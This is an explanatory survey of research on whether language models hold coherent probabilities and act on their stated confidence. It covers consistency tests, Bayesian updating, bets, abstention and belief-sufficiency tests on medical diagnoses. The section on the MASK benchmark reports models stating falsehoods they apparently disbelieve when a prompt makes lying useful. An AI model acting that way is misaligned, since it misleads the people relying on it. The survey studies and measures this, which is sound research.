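Li and colleagues used 160 items, each with three possible labels, only one of which was correct. Many items were pairs of sentences, where the first might imply the second, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not. If the answers were consistent, the probabilities of "yes" to the two questions would add up to 1. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the sum of the token probabilities differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs of questions. When the model wrote its probabilities out, the average difference fell to 0.122.

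The two measurements also erred in opposite directions. The probabilities for a pair should add up to 1, but the token probabilities added up to about 0.74 on average and the written ones to about 1.05. The model would lose money selling tickets at its token probabilities or buying them at its written ones, so its "degree of belief" depends on how it is measured.

The researchers also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. It missed by only 0.064 on average, but still by about five times what random variation between identical requests would produce. More capable models may satisfy this rule easily. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied it almost perfectly.

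A harder test divides a case into possibilities. Suppose a model says that a patient has a 30% chance of an illness. In answer to separate questions, it puts the chance at 50% for smokers and 10% for non-smokers, and says that 25% of such patients smoke. The last three figures imply

$$0.25 \times 0.50 + 0.75 \times 0.10 = 0.20$$

so the model has in effect given both 30% and 20% for the same patient. The general rule, the law of total probability, applies to any outcome X and any set of possibilities z of which exactly one holds:

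$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

The law of iterated expectation is the same idea in terms of averages. One's estimate before learning whether the patient smokes should equal the average of the estimates one would make after learning it, weighted by how likely each answer is.

The test does not show which figure is wrong. The 30% may be too high, but the figures would also agree if the model had said that half of such patients smoke, or that smokers have a 90% chance of the illness.

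Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, applied this law to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical diagnosis tasks. They asked each model for the probability of a condition with one fact about the patient withheld, the probability of the condition given each possible value of that fact, and the probability of each value. Even good statistical estimates do not fit together perfectly, so as a baseline they trained random forests, a standard prediction method, on the true probabilities with and without the extra fact. The language models were typically much less consistent than the random forests, and no model was the most consistent on every task. A model whose decisions fitted its stated probabilities did not necessarily do well on this test.

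Some of that inconsistency could come from wording. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tried to separate wording effects from conflicts in a model's judgments by asking each model some questions in three wordings. If the gap between the direct answer and the implied one is +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 across the three wordings, averaging the answers would remove it. If the gap is +0.5, +0.4 and +0.6, the model's judgments conflict, and averaging would still leave a gap of +0.5.

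Potash tested seven models on problems that required inferring a hidden fact. In one type of problem, the model had to judge from a news source's record whether the source was careful, and then how likely its latest claim was to be true. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation and measured gaps in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which magnify differences near 0% and 100%. The 30% and 20% in the smoking example are 0.54 apart on this scale.

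| | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

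The right-hand number can be larger than the average gap because it gives large gaps more weight and comes from a subset of the questions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same average gap, but most of GLM's comes from wording, while much of Gemini's persists across different wordings. DeepSeek was nearly exact on most questions and consistently wrong on a few.

For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the average gap was less than two percentage points. All seven models did well when the problem stated every probability and left only arithmetic. The largest gaps came from problems that described the evidence in words and asked about a claim with several parts, where Haiku averaged 0.80 and Gemini 0.64. Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence. The ranking is rough because the averages come from only 90 problems and the models ran at different reasoning settings.

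Potash also compared the answers with exact probabilities. In every model, larger gaps between the direct and implied answers went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. An evaluator without an answer key can therefore treat a large gap as a warning that an answer may be wrong. However, the more accurate answer differed by model. Where Gemini's gap was large, its direct answer was usually less accurate, while for Haiku and DeepSeek the implied answer was less accurate on average.

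### Changing a probability when evidence arrives

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after one learns evidence E:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

In the smoking example, let H be "the patient smokes" and E be "the patient has the illness". The probability of H is 25%, the probability of E given H is 50%, and the implied probability of E is 20%. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of H given E is 0.50 × 0.25 / 0.20, or 62.5%. If a model gives these figures but puts the chance that an ill patient smokes at 40%, its answers are inconsistent.

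The results vary with the model and the task. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models update more consistently with Bayes' theorem, with a correlation of 0.906 between consistency and the logarithm of model size. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, by Gupta, Corona and colleagues, found that models often started with a biased expectation about a coin but broadly followed the theorem as they saw more flips. Another possible explanation for the die experiment, then, is that the model's starting probabilities are off but it responds sensibly to evidence.

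*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports less favourable results. When they did not write out their reasoning, models from several families neither kept their probabilities consistent nor reliably computed simple updates, and this made them much worse at choosing which question to ask next. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) also find inconsistencies within models' own probabilities, using a technique they introduce to measure them. They are concerned with fields such as medicine and law, where the evidence often does not establish one correct answer and an evaluator may have nothing else to compare the probabilities with.

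The order of the questions can also affect a model's answers. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) tested two models on a scenario about whether someone is a doctor or a nurse. Both came close to the best possible judgments, but their final probabilities changed substantially depending on the order in which the researchers asked for the figures.

### A neutral question and a question under pressure

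*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model gives different answers to the same question when it has a reason to. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A "pressure prompt" makes a falsehood useful, for example by asking the model to write a press statement for an organization that the truth would embarrass. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally.

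The researchers ask the model the neutral question three times. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions, whose answers should agree with the direct one. A second language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. If the neutral replies conflict or the model does not know the answer, the model is classed as having "no belief" about the fact. If the model has a belief and clearly contradicts it under pressure, the benchmark counts this as a lie. A model that has a mistaken belief about the poverty rate and repeats it in the press statement is inaccurate but honest.

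Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025 or earlier. Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Some of the negative correlation may come from the scoring. When a model fails the consistency checks, the example is scored as "no belief" and cannot count as a lie. Larger models passed these checks more often, so more of their examples could count as lies.

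Calling a statement a lie also assumes an intention to mislead. The benchmark does not test whether the model has this intention, because the researchers wrote it into the scenarios. A model that writes a false press statement might be playing a role the prompt assigned. To check this, the researchers asked GPT-4o follow-up questions outside the role. Its admissions and denials agreed with the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of cases, so it could usually tell that its statement had been false when it was no longer under pressure.

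A follow-up question can also be less direct. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses questions whose answers should differ depending on whether the model believes its earlier false claim. For example, if a model says in character that a bridge is about to collapse, one could ask it for the quickest route across the river. A route over the bridge would suggest that the model did not believe the claim.

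MASK defines a belief as a consistent answer to a neutral question. This works well for detecting a model that changes its answer under pressure, but it cannot detect one that gives the same false answer with or without pressure, whether from ignorance or because its developers trained it to.

### Keeping to an unstated choice

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the game of twenty questions to test whether a model keeps a choice it has not stated. They told the model to secretly choose one item from a list of ten numbers or ten named things, and a second model tried to guess the choice by asking yes-or-no questions.

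After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation so far and, in the copy, asked the model which item it had selected. The question never appeared in the original game, so it could not influence later turns. They counted how often the reported choice changed from one turn to the next.

Most models changed their reported choice at least once in every game. GPT-4o changed its choice on 43% of turns when choosing among numbers and 23% when choosing among named things. For Seed-1.6, a ByteDance model, the rates were 17% and 11%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported a different number on every turn but changed its choice of named thing on only 12% of turns. Luo and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, so random sampling does not explain the changes in those models.

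A model can change its choice without contradicting its earlier answers. If it starts with a polar bear and later reports a panda, "yes" to "Is it a bear?" is true of both. The model that judged GPT-4o's answers in the games found no contradictions, even though GPT-4o's reported choice kept changing.

The most natural explanation is that the models often hadn't made a choice. A model can write "I have chosen" without any particular item in its activations, then produce one that fits its earlier answers when asked. The choices stayed fixed when the researchers wrote them into the conversation. Training can also help. In the one model that Luo and colleagues trained for stability, changes fell from 37% to 14% of turns, but its answers still contained contradictions in every game. Keeping a choice therefore seems to be a different ability from answering consistently.

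This result affects how to interpret a model's account of its earlier assumptions. If a model recommends a painkiller dose and an evaluator then asks what age it had in mind, the model may answer "an adult" because that fits the dose, having come up with the answer only when asked.

A model's probabilities can also drift during a conversation. Suppose a model has seen some coin flips and puts the chance of heads next at 60%. It then makes up more flips and treats them as data. Its forecast will rise in some runs and fall in others, but the average across runs should stay at 60%, because the invented flips contain no new information about the coin. This is called the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports earlier experiments in which language models violated it.

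*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's belief stays the same as a conversation gets longer. Every option in the multiple-choice questions was correct, so skill at solving problems could not raise a model's score. Further training on code and mathematics made models more consistent but also increased their logical failures. Larger size alone did not make models more consistent.

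### What disagreement and agreement can show

The gap between 30% and 20% in the smoking example has at least three possible explanations. The model may have no settled view of the patient's risk and may produce each number when asked, as it seems to do with the secret choice in twenty questions. It may have a settled view but report it unreliably. Or it may have understood the questions differently. If it took the 25% to be the share of smokers in the whole population, while half of the patients like this one smoke, then the direct answer of 30% is exactly right and the model's answers are consistent.

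An evaluator can partly separate these explanations. Repeating identical questions shows how much the answers vary by chance, and rewording them shows how much the answers depend on phrasing. The evaluator can also specify the same group of patients in every question to rule out different readings. If a gap remains after these checks, the model's judgments conflict. This doesn't show that the model has no belief, since people hold conflicting beliefs too.

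Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question satisfies the rule for opposites perfectly. Potash left out problems with probabilities near 0% or 100% because coherence is almost automatic there too. And a model that learned a false date in training will probably repeat it however the question is worded.

Asking about related facts makes the test stricter. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) treats correct answers about neighbouring facts as grounds for more confidence in a model's belief. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) examines whether a model that accepts A and "if A, then B" also accepts B, but describes question-answering as a "narrow window" on beliefs. Even a large set of related answers can agree because they share an assumption. For example, a model that assumes every patient is an adult will recommend the same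 painkiller dose however the question is worded, and may state 95% confidence each time.

Checking the model's answers against the law of total probability could expose that assumption. Suppose the model puts the chance that the dose is suitable at 95% for an adult and 5% for a small child, and gives a 10% chance that the patient is a small child. These answers imply an overall chance of 86%, which conflicts with the 95% the model stated. But the evaluator has to think of asking about adults and small children separately, and would have no reason to if they also assumed the patient was an adult.

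## Do models act on the confidence they state?

A hospital might let an AI assistant answer dosing questions on its own when it is at least 90% confident, and have it check a drug reference otherwise. This works only if the assistant's confidence affects its decision to check. Researchers test this by asking a model how confident it is, giving it a decision that should depend on that confidence, and comparing the two.

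In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether models act on their confidence, using bets, a search tool and a user who disputes the model's answer. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small. Depending on the test, they measured confidence from token probabilities, a stated probability or agreement among 100 samples.

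### Bets on future events

The bets concerned 366 questions from Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers first asked the model for its forecast. In a separate conversation, they gave it a market price and $100 to bet with.

Suppose the model believes that an event has a probability of 0.8, and the market price is 0.6, so a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 60 cents. If the model starts with $100 and stakes s dollars on Yes, it ends up with 100 + 2s/3 dollars if the event happens and 100 − s if it does not.

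The best stake depends on the utility function, which describes how much the model should value each amount of money. With linear utility, every dollar counts the same, so the model should maximize the money it expects to have:

$$0.8\left(100 + \tfrac{2s}{3}\right) + 0.2\,(100 - s) = 100 + \tfrac{s}{3}$$

This grows with s, so the model should stake all $100 on Yes, despite a 20% chance of losing everything. With logarithmic utility, each extra dollar matters less than the one before, and the model should maximize

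$$0.8 \ln\left(100 + \tfrac{2s}{3}\right) + 0.2 \ln(100 - s)$$

The best stake is now $50. In general, the Kelly criterion says that a bettor with logarithmic utility, a belief p and a lower price m should stake a share (p − m)/(1 − m) of its money on Yes. When the belief is below the price, the bettor should bet on No under either utility function. For example, at a price of 0.6, a model that gives the event a 55% chance should still bet against it.

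To check that the models could do this task, Pal and colleagues first had them bet on a fair coin at market prices of 0.25 and 0.75 for heads. GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed the best bet every time. Every model except Gemma always chose the right side, though Llama's stakes were off by $33 to $50. (The prompt itself contained a mistake. One of its worked examples recommended a $13.30 bet where the Kelly criterion gives $40.)

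On the Metaculus questions, no model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its measured confidence favoured. The GPT models often placed most of their bets on the other side. With logarithmic utility, most models would have come closer to the best stakes by betting nothing. Random variation explains little of this mismatch between bets and confidence, because a model's choices of side under the two utility functions were about 90% correlated.

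### Searching, and giving in to a user

For the second test, Pal and colleagues measured the models' confidence on 400 trivia questions. They then asked the same questions in separate conversations and offered a search tool that would give "reliably correct answers", for use only when the model was unsure.

Since "unsure" has no exact threshold, the researchers only checked whether models searched less often as their confidence rose. They sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between a group's confidence and how often the model answered without searching. A score of +1 means this rate rose with every step in confidence, but because the score only measures order, a model could get +1 and still search far too rarely. Most scores were positive but well below 1, and Mistral's stated confidence was almost unrelated to how often it searched. Some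 models skipped the search even when their confidence was close to zero.

In the third test, the user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should give in more often on answers it doubts. The researchers scored this in the same way on code, factual questions, graduate-level science and school maths. When they measured confidence from token probabilities, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88, GPT-4o 0.84, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44 and Llama 0.04. When they measured Llama's confidence from repeated samples instead, its score rose to 0.59. Llama's replies to the user were the same in both cases, so the choice of measurement caused much of its apparent inconsistency.

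Across the three tests, consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with task performance but only 0.17 with calibration. The individual correlations with calibration ranged from −0.46 to 0.69 and are imprecise because they are based on only seven models, or three where the measure was repeated sampling. Still, one would expect a weak link, since calibration scores don't measure decisions.

### When wrong answers cost points

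In Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, the decision is whether to answer at all. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs λ points and abstaining scores zero. A model with confidence c should therefore answer only if

$$c - (1 - c)\lambda \ge 0, \quad\text{or}\quad c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. The penalty barely affected the models' decisions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5 mini's stated confidence averaged 67%. It should usually have abstained at penalties of 10 or more, but its decisions followed the rule only 25.6% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. *MIRROR* (2026) similarly found that models that identified their own weaknesses better than chance failed to act on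 this in 56.2% of cases in their weak areas.

Other experiments have found a closer link between models' confidence and their actions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models accept or decline contracts and found their choices approximately rational given their stated chances of success, allowing for some risk aversion. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions before adding an option to abstain. In all four models they analysed, both stated confidence and token probabilities predicted which questions the model would later decline. The models also adjusted their abstentions when the researchers told them what confidence threshold to use.

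These results are compatible because a model may abstain on the questions it is least sure of, yet fail to work out that a ten-point penalty means it should answer only when it is more than 91% confident.

Kumaran and colleagues also altered one model's activations to change its confidence. The model abstained less often when they raised its confidence and more often when they lowered it, which is some evidence that confidence affects abstention. However, they chose the alteration partly by how likely the model was to abstain, which builds some of the effect into the method.

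### Answering because of invented numbers

A model's decision can also change a lot while its stated probability hardly moves. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. Each model could give a probability, search the web or decline to answer because the outcome was unpredictable.

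Models gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two past prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of technical indicators. The average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

Aggarwal then replaced the panel's contents with figures from other dates, adjusted to be consistent with each other. Models answered 36.8% of the time with this invented panel and 37.6% with the real one, compared with 24.5% for a shorter panel. These rates varied widely between models. The three Claude models went from 1.4% with the short panel to 40.3% with either full one, while four models never answered and three nearly always did. All 12 could read the panels, since they got 99.9% right when they answered questions that the figures did settle.

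It is less clear that the models contradicted themselves, because "answering" included giving a client a probability near 50%, such as "52%", which expresses little confidence either way. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% count as answers, the rate with the full panel in the first experiment falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. The results are better evidence that something other than the stated probability determines whether a model answers.

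When the models first had to say whether a question was knowable, the share of questions they answered fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. They called 90% of the questions unknowable and answered only 0.4% of those. An equally long reminder to be thorough lowered the share only to 47.6%.

### Guessing at a hidden king

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, had models report a belief and act on it in the same response. The models played a chess variant in which players can secretly transfer the king's royal status to another piece, and capturing the royal piece wins. On every turn, the model gave a move and its probabilities for which enemy piece was royal.

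Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had rated more likely than not to be royal, and only one of them was. Four other configurations did better on smaller samples, ranging from two correct out of 14 for GPT-5 mini to four out of eight for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Most of this looks like a problem with what the model believed. After the opening moves, no method Joshi tested could reliably do better than assigning equal probability to each of the opponent's pieces, so the model should have given every piece a low probability. The same model had also come last on ConfidenceBench.

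It is harder to tell whether the model's moves followed its beliefs, because taking an ordinary piece is often a good move in chess. On 67 of the 91 turns where it named at least two suspects for the royal piece and made a capture, the captured piece was not one of the suspects. In one game, the model gave 70% and 20% to two squares, captured on a third for tactical reasons, and won because the royal piece happened to be there.

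### Separating errors of belief from errors of decision

An experimenter who controls both the correct probability and the penalties can measure the two kinds of error separately. Suppose a forecaster must decide whether to issue a hail warning. The penalty is 7 for a needless warning and 3 for a missed storm, so a warning is worthwhile if the probability of hail is at least 70%. If the true probability is 80%, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 for warning and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for not warning. Decision theorists call the difference of 1.0 the regret of not warning.

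Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, divide this regret into two parts. Let L(a) be the expected cost of an action under the true probability. Write a* for the best action, â for the model's action and a′ for the action that would be best if the model's reported probability were true. Then

$$\underbrace{L(\hat a) - L(a^*)}_{\text{regret}} = \underbrace{L(a') - L(a^*)}_{\text{belief error}} + \underbrace{L(\hat a) - L(a')}_{\text{decision error}}$$

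A model that reports 60% and does not warn has a belief error of 1.0 and no decision error. If it reports 80% and does not warn, the whole loss is a decision error. If it reports 60% but warns anyway, the decision error is −1.0, which cancels the belief error. A negative decision error suggests that the model based its decision on a better belief than the one it reported.

The researchers gave models tables of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome. They asked for the probability of the outcome in a new case and, in separate conversations, for decisions at nine cost ratios. Several leading models made no errors with at most one feature when they reasoned before answering. The results for five features are shown below as a share of the largest possible loss.

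| | Regret | Belief error | Decision error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| Qwen 3.6, no reasoning | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

For both GPT models, reasoning removed most of the decision error but none of the belief error. Some of that belief error may come from an assumption the models never stated. In Sun and colleagues' tables, the outcome depended only on how many features were present, but the prompt did not mention this. When they instead calculated the correct probability from past cases with exactly the same features, average regret fell by 25%.

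Training can also improve a model's forecasts without much improving its decisions. Rewarding a small model, Qwen3-8B, for accurate hail forecasts cut its belief error by 0.125. Its regret fell by 0.111 when its forecast was still in the conversation, but by only 0.024 when it made the decision in a separate conversation.

### Why would a model bet against its own forecast?

Suppose a model forecasts an event at 80%, sees a market price of 60% and bets on No. The forecast may be a poor measure of what the model relied on when it bet, as the two scores for Llama suggest. Pal and colleagues find this explanation convincing but think models may also have no fixed confidence.

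The model saw the price only when it had to bet, so it may have treated the price as evidence. This is sensible, but it does not explain a bet on No. With any belief between 60% and 80%, the model should still choose Yes. A revised belief of 70% would only reduce the best stake under logarithmic utility from $50 to $25. The exception is a model that adopts the price completely, because it has no reason to prefer either side but the prompt still requires a bet.

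Models also don't always bet in line with a market price they can see. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), Claude cited the market in every forecast but bet against it 58% of the time. It also tended to stake more when it was less confident. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the best stake depends on the gap between belief and price. Under the Kelly criterion, a bettor would stake 25% of their money on an outcome they think is 40% likely if it is priced at 20%, but only 20% on one they think is 80% likely if it is priced at 75%.

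A model's preferences might also explain why its actions don't match its stated confidence. Risk aversion, like a revised belief, can make a model bet less, but it can't make the model switch sides. Other preferences, such as a tendency to say No, could make it switch. When wrong answers lose points, a model that prefers to answer looks the same as one that fails to calculate how confident it should be before answering. Formal tests that assume no utility function avoid part of this problem, and the newest models are more consistent on them.

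The model may also apply the wrong decision rule. The coin toss makes this less likely for most of Pal and colleagues' models, though a fair coin is an easy case. Finally, the two prompts create different contexts. The betting prompt told the model to form its own estimate before looking at the price, and this second estimate may have differed from the first. Text in the context can also strongly affect a decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that when researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's action followed that reasoning.

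Sun and colleagues' design best separates these explanations. They tested GPT-5.5 in three ways: with the probability and the decision in separate conversations, with both in one conversation, and with only the reported probability and the costs, without the original data. With reasoning, its decisions matched the reported probability 98.4%, 99.8% and 100% of the time, respectively. The 100% result shows that it could apply the decision rule, so its few mismatches in the other two tests probably came from using a different probability when it decided. Without reasoning, the figures were 87.0%, 89.9% and 87.7%. Supplying the probability hardly helped, which suggests that the model had trouble turning a probability into a decision, although it may not have relied fully on the number it was given.

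Nobody has yet run this comparison on the Metaculus bets in the studies above. It would require asking for a forecast with the price visible, so that the forecast reflects any effect of the price, and then comparing bets made with and without that forecast in the conversation. If a model still chose the wrong side when given only a probability and a price, swapping Yes and No in the question could help show whether it prefers one answer or is miscalculating. A model that prefers No would keep choosing No after the swap.

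## Can a model's belief be inferred from its decisions?

A researcher has to assume what a model is trying to achieve before saying that its bet contradicts its forecast. Pal and colleagues told their models which utility function to maximize, but nobody knows whether the models adopted it. Similarly, a doctor who leaves a patient untreated may think that the patient is probably well or that the treatment is worse than the illness.

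For people, the classic answer from decision theory is Savage's theorem, which Wilder cites. It shows that anyone whose preferences are coherent enough acts as if maximizing expected utility under some set of probabilities, and those probabilities can count as the person's beliefs. Language models are not that coherent, partly because sampling can lead them to different decisions on the same facts. Wilder has co-written two studies that use weaker standards. Yamin and colleagues test whether a probability the model reports could be the belief behind its decisions. Smolin and Wilder work back from a model's answers and decisions to a belief that would explain them.

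### A report that leaves something out

Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them turn out to be ill, so the reports are perfectly calibrated. In separate conversations, the model decides which of these patients to treat.

| | Ill | Well | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Untreated | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| All | 30 | 70 | 30% |

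If the model had used only the 30% figure, it could not have told the ill patients from the others, and about 12 of the 40 people it treated would have been ill. In fact 20 were, so something in the patients' records affected its decisions but is missing from its reports.

A calibration test cannot detect this, because it compares reports only with outcomes. Belief sufficiency is the condition that the action adds nothing once the report is known:

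$$P(\text{ill} \mid \text{report, action}) = P(\text{ill} \mid \text{report})$$

Here the left side is 50% or 17%, depending on the action, and the right side is 30%. Reports can be sufficient without being accurate. If the model had reported 80% for all 100 patients and picked 40 of them at random to treat, its reports would have been sufficient but badly wrong.

### Why the test needs no utility function

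Let p be the model's belief that a patient is ill, and let u(a, ill) and u(a, well) be the values it places on action a in each case. The expected value of the action is

$$V_a(p) = p\,u(a, \text{ill}) + (1-p)\,u(a, \text{well})$$

If a model's probability of illness, p, is 30% for each of 100 patients, the expected value of treating is the same for every patient, and so is the expected value of not treating. A cautious model might treat everyone, one reluctant to treat might treat nobody, and one indifferent between the two might treat 40 patients at random. Whatever the model values, a belief of 30% for everyone gives it no basis for singling out the patients who are ill, so if it does, 30% was not its whole belief.

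Yamin and colleagues also allow for randomness. They assume that the agent chooses each action a with some probability $q_a$, and that it picks these probabilities to maximize

$$\sum_a q_a V_a(p) - C(q)$$

where C is a convex function that makes some mixtures of actions costlier than others. One choice of C gives an agent that chooses almost at random when the options are nearly equal. Another gives an agent that prefers to stay close to a default policy, as many training methods encourage language models to do. Sufficiency still follows, because the agent's choice depends on the patient only through p. It even holds for agents that weigh losses more heavily than gains or distort probabilities, as people often do.

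The argument assumes that the value of an action depends only on whether the patient is ill. Suppose the 40 treated patients are all over 70, and the model considers a missed diagnosis more harmful at that age. If older patients are also ill more often, the model will treat more of the ill patients without knowing anything extra about who is ill. Because such preferences could explain any behaviour, Yamin and colleagues exclude them and count the pattern as part of the model's belief. Some convention of this kind is unavoidable, but the harm from a missed diagnosis does vary between patients. A failed test therefore shows that the model's stated estimate does not account for its decisions, but not that the model has a better estimate.

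### Do decisions move with the report?

Even a model that reports random probabilities and takes random actions passes the sufficiency test, because its actions carry no information. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a second test, which checks whether the model's actions shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises.

With two actions, this means that treatment should become steadily more common (or steadily less). A third option, such as declining to diagnose, complicates matters because it might become more common at first and then less so. Let $d_a = u(a, \text{ill}) - u(a, \text{well})$, which is how much more the model values an action when the patient is ill. For any two reports p < p′, the condition is

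$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a \;\le\; \sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a$$

For example, suppose d is 1 for diagnosing the illness, 0.4 for deferring and 0 for ruling it out. When the report is 20%, the model diagnoses 10% of patients, defers on 30% and rules out the illness in 60%, so the sum is 0.22. When the report is 60%, it diagnoses 50%, defers on 30% and rules out the illness in 20%, so the sum rises to 0.62, as it should.

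The condition follows from the fact that the agent chooses the best mixture at each belief. Write q for its mixture at p and q′ for its mixture at p′. Then

$$\sum_a q_a V_a(p) - C(q) \ge \sum_a q'_a V_a(p) - C(q')$$

$$\sum_a q'_a V_a(p') - C(q') \ge \sum_a q_a V_a(p') - C(q)$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels C. Since $V_a(p') - V_a(p) = (p'-p)\,d_a$, what remains is

$$(p'-p)\Big(\sum_a q'_a d_a - \sum_a q_a d_a\Big) \ge 0$$

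and p′ is larger than p, so the second bracket cannot be negative. The general condition, cyclic monotonicity, also covers beliefs about more than two outcomes.

The values $d_a$ are unknown, so Yamin and colleagues search for any set of values between 0 and 1 that makes the sum rise. They sort the reports into five groups, from low to high, and find the largest margin by which the sum can rise at every step where the mixture of actions changes. A negative margin means that no set of values works. The test is lenient. A model that treated patients less often the more likely they were to be ill would pass, because the values can be chosen to fit a preference for treating healthy people.

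Without assumptions about the model's preferences, its reports and decisions can show only whether these two conditions hold. Yamin and colleagues prove that a near-rational agent with the reported belief could behave exactly as the model does if and only if both conditions hold.

### Results on four diagnoses

Yamin and colleagues used four medical tasks. In two, which used real data, the model had to judge whether a hospital patient had structural heart disease and whether a respondent to a US health survey had diabetes or prediabetes. In the other two, it had to judge whether a child had a fever and whether a crying baby had colic. The researchers drew the cases for these two tasks from networks of probabilities built by an expert in paediatrics.

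The researchers tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions. In one conversation, the model reported a probability. In another, it wrote whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. They turned these replies into three actions: diagnosing the condition, ruling it out and deferring.

They first estimated the mutual information between action and outcome conditional on the report, which is zero if the action adds no information about the outcome beyond the report. In all 16 model-task pairings, the estimate was above zero and its 95% interval excluded zero, so they rejected the hypothesis that the report is sufficient.

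To measure the shortfall, they trained one random forest to predict the outcome from the report and another to predict it from the report and the action, then calculated how much adding the action reduced the squared error. In the example of 100 patients, predicting 30% for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.21. Predicting 50% for the treated patients and 17% for the others gives 0.183, a reduction of 12.7%. The table gives the percentage reduction for the real tests.

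| | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | about 30 | 15.2 |
| Average | 16.3 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 7.7 | |

(The averages imply the value for Llama on diabetes, which has a 95% interval of 20.6 to 39.0.)

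Llama's reports left out the most, and all four models left something out on heart disease. The shortfall varied a lot by model and task. DeepSeek had the largest on heart disease but little or none on the other tasks, and Llama accounts for almost all of the average shortfall on diabetes. In eight of the 16 pairings, the 95% interval for the improvement was entirely above zero.

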